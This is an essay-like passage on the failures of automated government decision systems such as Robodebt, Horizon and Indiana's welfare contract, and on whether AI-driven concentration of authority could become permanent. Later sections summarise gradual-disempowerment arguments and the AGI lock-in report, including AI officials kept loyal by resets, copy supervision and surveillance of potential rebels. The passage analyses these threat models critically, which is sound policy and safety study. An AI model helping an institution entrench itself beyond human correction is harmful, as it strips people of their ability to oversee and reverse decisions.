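A random check need not involve many cases. If 2 per cent of an office's decisions are wrong, a random sample of 200 has a 98 per cent chance of including at least one of them. The Home Office checked about this many of its asylum summaries, which was enough to reveal a high failure rate. Appeals are a poor substitute because people who are ill, frightened or unable to get advice often don't appeal. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that disability or distress left some recipients unable even to answer the department's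 letters.

### Why it took so long

| | Robodebt | Horizon |
|---|---|---|
| System introduced | 2015 | 1999 |
| Widespread criticism or first major press report | 2016 | 2009 |
| Decisive court judgment | November 2019 | December 2019 |
| Main collective remedy | Settlement in 2020 | Act of Parliament in 2024 |
| First inquiry report | 2023 | 2025 |

Public bodies used both systems widely, and in both cases officials had warnings years before a court intervened. The people affected saw their own debts or shortfalls but could not see how many others had the same problem. The department and the Post Office could see this, but both had money and reputations at stake. They also had better lawyers and were able to wait. An institution can concede individual cases and keep the practice that caused them, as the Australian government did, so the number of successful appeals is a misleading sign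 of how well a check works.

Some of these delays would be easy to shorten. Tribunals could publish rulings that affect many people, and a law could require an agency that loses on a general point either to appeal or to stop. Courts could order a defendant to preserve and disclose error logs as soon as someone seriously challenges a system. These measures would cost money and sometimes interrupt systems that work well. Stopping every payment after one tribunal ruling could hurt far more people than it helped, so an agency might instead suspend only the disputed rule.

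A court that understood income averaging could judge the method on a page of arithmetic, but it can't inspect a language model's reasoning in the same way. It could still test the model if the office had kept the same version and settings. An expert could submit a claimant's file a hundred times, then change one fact and see whether the answers changed. Misra and her lawyers had no comparable opportunity to test Horizon.

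### When the reviewer uses the same system

The successful challenges depended on evidence from outside the system. Tribunal members could ask for fortnightly payslips instead of averages, and the experts in the Horizon lawsuit examined records of the software's faults. In principle, the department's internal reviewers could judge a debt independently, but if they accepted the tax data as proof of fortnightly earnings, they had no independent evidence to check the debt against.

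Courts may be moving towards more shared tools. Rose (2026) reported in *Courts cannot be left behind in AI rush, says minister* that Sarah Sackman, a British justice minister, warned that courts must not remain "stuck in the analogue age" while big law firms adopt AI. British prosecutors are also due to get AI tools for disclosure, which involves finding material that the defence is entitled to see, according to Law360's *AI Disclosure Reforms May Shift UK Fraud Fight Tactics*. These tools could reduce long delays, which are also an injustice. But failures of disclosure were central to the Post Office cases. If the investigator's and prosecutor's models both overlook a document, the defence may never learn that it exists.

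Even ordinary office software can affect a reviewer's independence. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* refers to a fault in the English courts' own software that made evidence disappear or seem lost. The BBC, which revealed the problem in August 2025, reported that the benefits appeals tribunal was thought to be the worst affected. The courts service said it had found no evidence that any outcomes had changed.

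If the warehouse worker's tribunal used the same model as the benefits office, its members might read a summary that also left out the consultant's letter, and uphold the decision. The office could then cite the ruling as proof that its system was accurate, and a regulator counting successful appeals would see fewer of them.

It would be safer if the tribunal used software only to schedule hearings and search the file, and at least one member read the original medical evidence and scored the claim before seeing the office's result. This would take longer than reading a summary. If the tribunal didn't have time to do this for every appeal, it could do it for a random sample and publish how often the full reading changed the outcome.

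## Whether concentrated authority can later be undone

A tribunal that scores a sample of claims by hand needs members who know how to score them. If it stops training them, it may have nobody to take over when it finds a fault in its software. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets two conditions for calling this kind of loss permanent. People must have lost meaningful influence over important decisions and have no realistic way to get it back. Australian welfare recipients met only the first condition under Robodebt. They could do little about the scheme for about four years, but the courts could still stop it.

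### When institutions stop needing people

*Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that people could lose their influence without any AI system seizing power. Governments and companies have served people's interests partly because they needed people to work, pay taxes and carry out orders. Anyone an institution needs can resist it by refusing, striking or leaking. The Post Office's subpostmasters, for example, would have had one fewer witness if software had been doing Richard Roll's job on Horizon at Fujitsu. Roll told the BBC in 2015 that staff there could change branch accounts remotely, which the Post Office had denied.

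The argument has five steps, and the evidence for the early ones is much better than for the later ones.

| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| Institutions treat people better when they depend on them | Observed in part, though votes, laws and conscience matter too |
| Software takes over the work | Observed in some offices, such as Dutch student grants |
| Staff can no longer refuse, leak or strike | Follows where no staff remain, but nobody has measured the effect |
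| Weakness in one system spreads to the others | Forecast |
| Nobody can reverse the change | Forecast |

Suppose a government came to raise most of its revenue by taxing AI companies instead of wages. It would lose less money in a general strike, and the companies would have more influence over its laws. Voters might object, but they would have to organise through media largely written by the same companies' systems. Kulveit and colleagues add that making each AI system do what its designers intend would not solve the problem. A system built to follow a benefits office's instructions would still follow them if the office ignored claimants.

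People often reply that one part of society can correct another, since states regulate companies and culture influences states. *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, accepts this but argues that all these systems would be relying less on people at the same time, which is again the problem of correlated errors. But the essay assumes that courts, armies, companies and newspapers would all automate at roughly the same time, and courts have so far automated much more slowly than companies.

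The first step is also weaker than it looks. Pensioners do little paid work, yet governments court them because they vote. The injured warehouse worker has no labour to withhold either. She depends on legal rights and on other people's willingness to enforce them, so the danger for her is that those people disappear. Oil-rich states, which can pay their bills without taxing their citizens much, are an imperfect test. Many give their citizens little say, but Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Good institutions can apparently survive when a government stops needing its citizens' money, though Norway still needs Norwegians to run its courts and ministries.

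Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe only the feedback that makes matters worse and say little about people noticing what is happening and organising against it. Luddite textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and in 2023 the Writers Guild of America went on strike partly to get rules on the use of AI. Jedlička also expects the United States, the European Union and China to adopt AI at different speeds and under different laws, which makes a single worldwide decline less likely.

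He is right that a society is unlikely to give up its influence without a fight, but resistance that arrives late may achieve little. He concedes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. A strike works best while the employer still needs the strikers, and the writers could bargain because the studios still needed scripts.

Ministers and shareholders have selfish reasons to keep control, and could ask AI advisers to warn them if they were losing it. Competition could weaken this safeguard, since a company that stops to consult its directors may lose to one that doesn't. The safeguard also might not protect claimants, who could lose their power while a minister kept all of hers.

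### Learning from a record the system has shaped

A mistake can also become permanent if it leaves no evidence that it was a mistake. Suppose a benefits system gives too few points to people whose pain varies from day to day. Most of them don't appeal, so the office records their claims as correctly refused. It then trains the next version on its past decisions, and the new system learns to refuse similar claims.

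Language models face a general version of this problem as more of the available training text comes from earlier models. A model trained repeatedly on its own output tends to lose rare information first and accuracy later. In *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, Hodel and West (2025) tested whether using several different models slows this loss.

The researchers took a small collection of Wikipedia text and divided it equally among 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of a model. Each copy trained on its share and then wrote new text. The researchers pooled and shuffled the copies' output, divided it among them again and repeated the process for ten rounds. After each round, they measured how well the models predicted real Wikipedia text that was not in the training data.

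A single model had the best average score over the first two or three rounds, depending on the type of model, because it had all the data, but it then deteriorated quickly. Over all ten rounds, a group of four models did best. The group of 16 started badly, since each model had only a sixteenth of the text, but improved as the rounds went on. Hodel and West suggest that a model learns little from text it could have generated itself and more from text by a model that has learned different things.

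The models were tiny by current standards, and most had about 125 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). When the researchers used models nearly three times as large, the best number of models over ten rounds rose from four to 16, which is some reason to think the effect doesn't vanish with size. But the leading models are thousands of times larger than these, and their developers keep old human writing and filter what they add. Replacing a tenth of the artificial text with real text in each round also helped in the experiment, and it helped the single model most.

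The design also makes it hard to credit diversity alone, because using more models meant training each one on less text, which was an advantage once the text had become bad. Hodel and West acknowledge this but found that the amount of data could not explain the whole difference. One modest lesson a benefits office could draw is to keep some decisions that people made without the system and train on those as well.

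Retraining on users' work does not always reduce variety. Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026), in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*, modelled writers who each have a preferred style but are drawn towards the style of a shared model. If λ is the strength of that pull, from 0 to 1, each writer ends up with

(1 − λ) × own preferred style + λ × the model's style

When a model pulls every writer towards its own style with the same strength, λ, the difference between any two writers' styles is 1 − λ times the difference between their preferences, because the model's style cancels out. At λ = 0.8, their styles end up a fifth as far apart as they would prefer. Retraining the model on their writing changes the style they converge towards but not how close together they get. A model personalised to each writer can preserve more of the variety.

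The theory covers style rather than knowledge, and it assumes that writers' preferences never change. After years of reading a model's summaries, an experienced caseworker might keep her own view of what makes an account credible, but a new colleague who had learned the job from those summaries might have no separate view. The model's influence would then be permanent, even if the office later stopped using the model.

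### Have scientists narrowed their topics?

Science offers the largest test of whether AI is already narrowing what people study. In *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024) examined 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences and identified 310,957 that used AI methods. They used software to place each paper in a mathematical space where similar papers lie close together, then measured how much of that space a sample of papers spanned.

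Samples of AI papers covered a 4.63 per cent narrower range of topics than samples of other papers, and the gap appeared in more than 70 per cent of over 200 subfields. AI papers were also associated with 22 per cent less engagement between scientists in later work. But individual scientists had good reason to use AI, since those who did published about three times as many papers as those who didn't and received nearly five times as many citations. The narrowing seemed to come from the availability of data rather than from funding or a topic's popularity. It could reinforce itself, because a question nobody studies produces no data to attract researchers.

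*When AI Meets Science* (2026) also found that AI-based papers from 2004 to 2024 were concentrated on fewer topics. But neither comparison shows that science as a whole has narrowed. AI papers made up only 0.75 per cent of those Hao and colleagues examined, so they could cover fewer topics while the rest of science stayed as broad as before. Most of the AI papers used older techniques such as image classifiers, and the results for language models were preliminary.

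Two later studies of science as a whole found little sign of narrowing after language models spread. *Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era* (Zheng, Hong and colleagues, 2026) followed 775,323 scientists, mainly in biomedicine. In 2025, 35.5 per cent of them published in a field that was new to them, up from 30.4 per cent in 2022, and papers became less concentrated in a few topics. Scientists whose writing showed more signs of AI explored more widely, but they had already done so before ChatGPT, so the tools may account for little of this difference.

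Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, compared the vocabulary of 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025. The variety of topics stayed flat in physics and mathematics and fell in computer science, where the decline began long before 2022 and has slowed slightly since 2021. In the health and life sciences, variety appeared to drop sharply after 2022, but most of that drop came from journals standardising their formats, which the researchers found by removing 105 stock phrases about matters such as licensing and authors' contributions.

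Their measure is blunt because almost any two papers share so few terms that they look different. It also can't detect when scientists reach the same conclusions about different topics. Still, anyone who claims that language models have already narrowed science has to explain why it doesn't appear in these two studies.

### Rules built to last

Somebody might also make a set of rules permanent on purpose. In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman conclude that with artificial general intelligence, an institution could pursue almost any set of values for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. By artificial general intelligence they mean AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any person. They do not argue that such an outcome is likely.

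Past regimes fell because leaders died, supporters deserted them, foreigners invaded or new technology changed what people believed. AI could remove several of these causes. AI officials would not grow old, and loyal systems could watch anyone who might rebel. An institution could also store its values in an AI system that answers questions about new situations, and keep copies around the world. If each copy of a piece of data had an independent 1 per cent chance of corruption, a majority of three copies would be wrong about 0.03 per cent of the time, and a majority of five about 0.001 per cent.

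Keeping those officials loyal while they learn is the harder problem. Finnveden and his co-authors suggest resetting them often to a tested version, having less experienced copies supervise them, and taking majority votes among systems with slightly different backgrounds. Votes would remove random drift but not a fault all the systems shared. The report doesn't claim to have ruled out every source of drift.

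Such an institution would also need overwhelming military and economic power, or the agreement of most of those who hold it. Until it had one or the other, rivals could destroy it. The authors worry that even then, a cyberattack might do more damage in a centralised world than in a divided one. They think a natural disaster is unlikely to end the institution, and name a more powerful alien civilisation as the main outside threat.

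Holden Karnofsky (2021) called lock-in one of the weakest parts of his argument that this century could shape the very long-term future, and his earlier treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy" (*Weak point in "most important century": lock-in*). Forethought published a much more detailed case for it, but that case depends on machines that can replace every human supporter, and nobody can test a prediction about millions of years.

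Permanence can be desirable. English judges have kept the security of tenure they gained in 1701, and Finnveden and his co-authors note that some stability may be necessary to preserve democracy. They suggest that an institution could resist every change except those made through an approved route, such as voting. That route would have to let voters change the system itself as well as choose who operates it.

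### Indiana goes back to caseworkers

The record is mixed on whether concentrated authority lasts. Some institutions have adapted and some dominant systems have been displaced, but the big credit rating agencies kept nearly all of their market after 2008. Britain's Gauge Act of 1846 settled a dispute over the width of railway track, and most British trains still run on the width it favoured. Jedlička cites the act as a decision that steered a whole industry. States also have reasons to keep alternatives to foreign suppliers, as Switzerland did when it funded its own language model. People can see from an alternative abroad that their own system is failing, but they still depend on their own system to process their claims.

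Indiana automated much of its welfare system and then partly reversed the change. In December 2006 it signed a ten-year, $1.3 billion (approximate) contract for IBM and its partners to modernise applications for food stamps, Medicaid (public health insurance) and cash benefits. Instead of dealing with a caseworker who knew their file, claimants now applied online or by telephone and sent documents to a central office, and software assigned each task to whichever worker was free. About 1,500 state employees moved to a contractor.

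The new system started in October 2007 and reached 59 of Indiana's 92 counties. Virginia Eubanks reported in *Automating Inequality* (2018) that the state denied more than a million applications between 2006 and 2008, 54 per cent more than between 2001 and 2003. Much of that period came before the new system, so the system can't have caused the whole increase. But many people lost benefits for "failure to cooperate", which could mean the office had mislaid a document. Omega Young lost her Medicaid after she missed an appointment because she was in hospital with cancer, and she won her appeal the day after she died.

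Claimants complained, and so did legislators, including some from the governor's own party. In October 2009 Governor Mitch Daniels cancelled the contract. The state kept much of the technology and some of the contractors but brought back local caseworkers and face-to-face meetings. It introduced this hybrid one region at a time and took until 2012 to cover the whole state, longer than the original system had run.

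Indiana had paid IBM about $437 million, and the two sides sued each other. A court eventually set the state's damages at $128 million, the closest public figure for what the failure cost, though it doesn't show the cost of rebuilding. The court subtracted what the state still owed IBM, leaving IBM to pay about $78 million. The Indiana Supreme Court upheld that result in 2019, nearly ten years after the cancellation.

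Indiana shows that an institution can return to its old method, but it had advantages that would have disappeared with time. The old method was still running in 33 counties. Many former caseworkers were still in local offices, working for the contractor. Federal rules had required state employees to make the final decisions on food stamps and Medicaid, so some officials still knew how to make them. The Dutch student grants agency, which had no such officials left, would have found it much harder to go back.

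An agency could keep these advantages deliberately by leaving one region on the old method and rotating staff through it. Processing each claim there would cost more, and claimants might wait longer. But the agency would have trained staff, a record of decisions the software had not influenced, and a way to check whether the software outperformed them.
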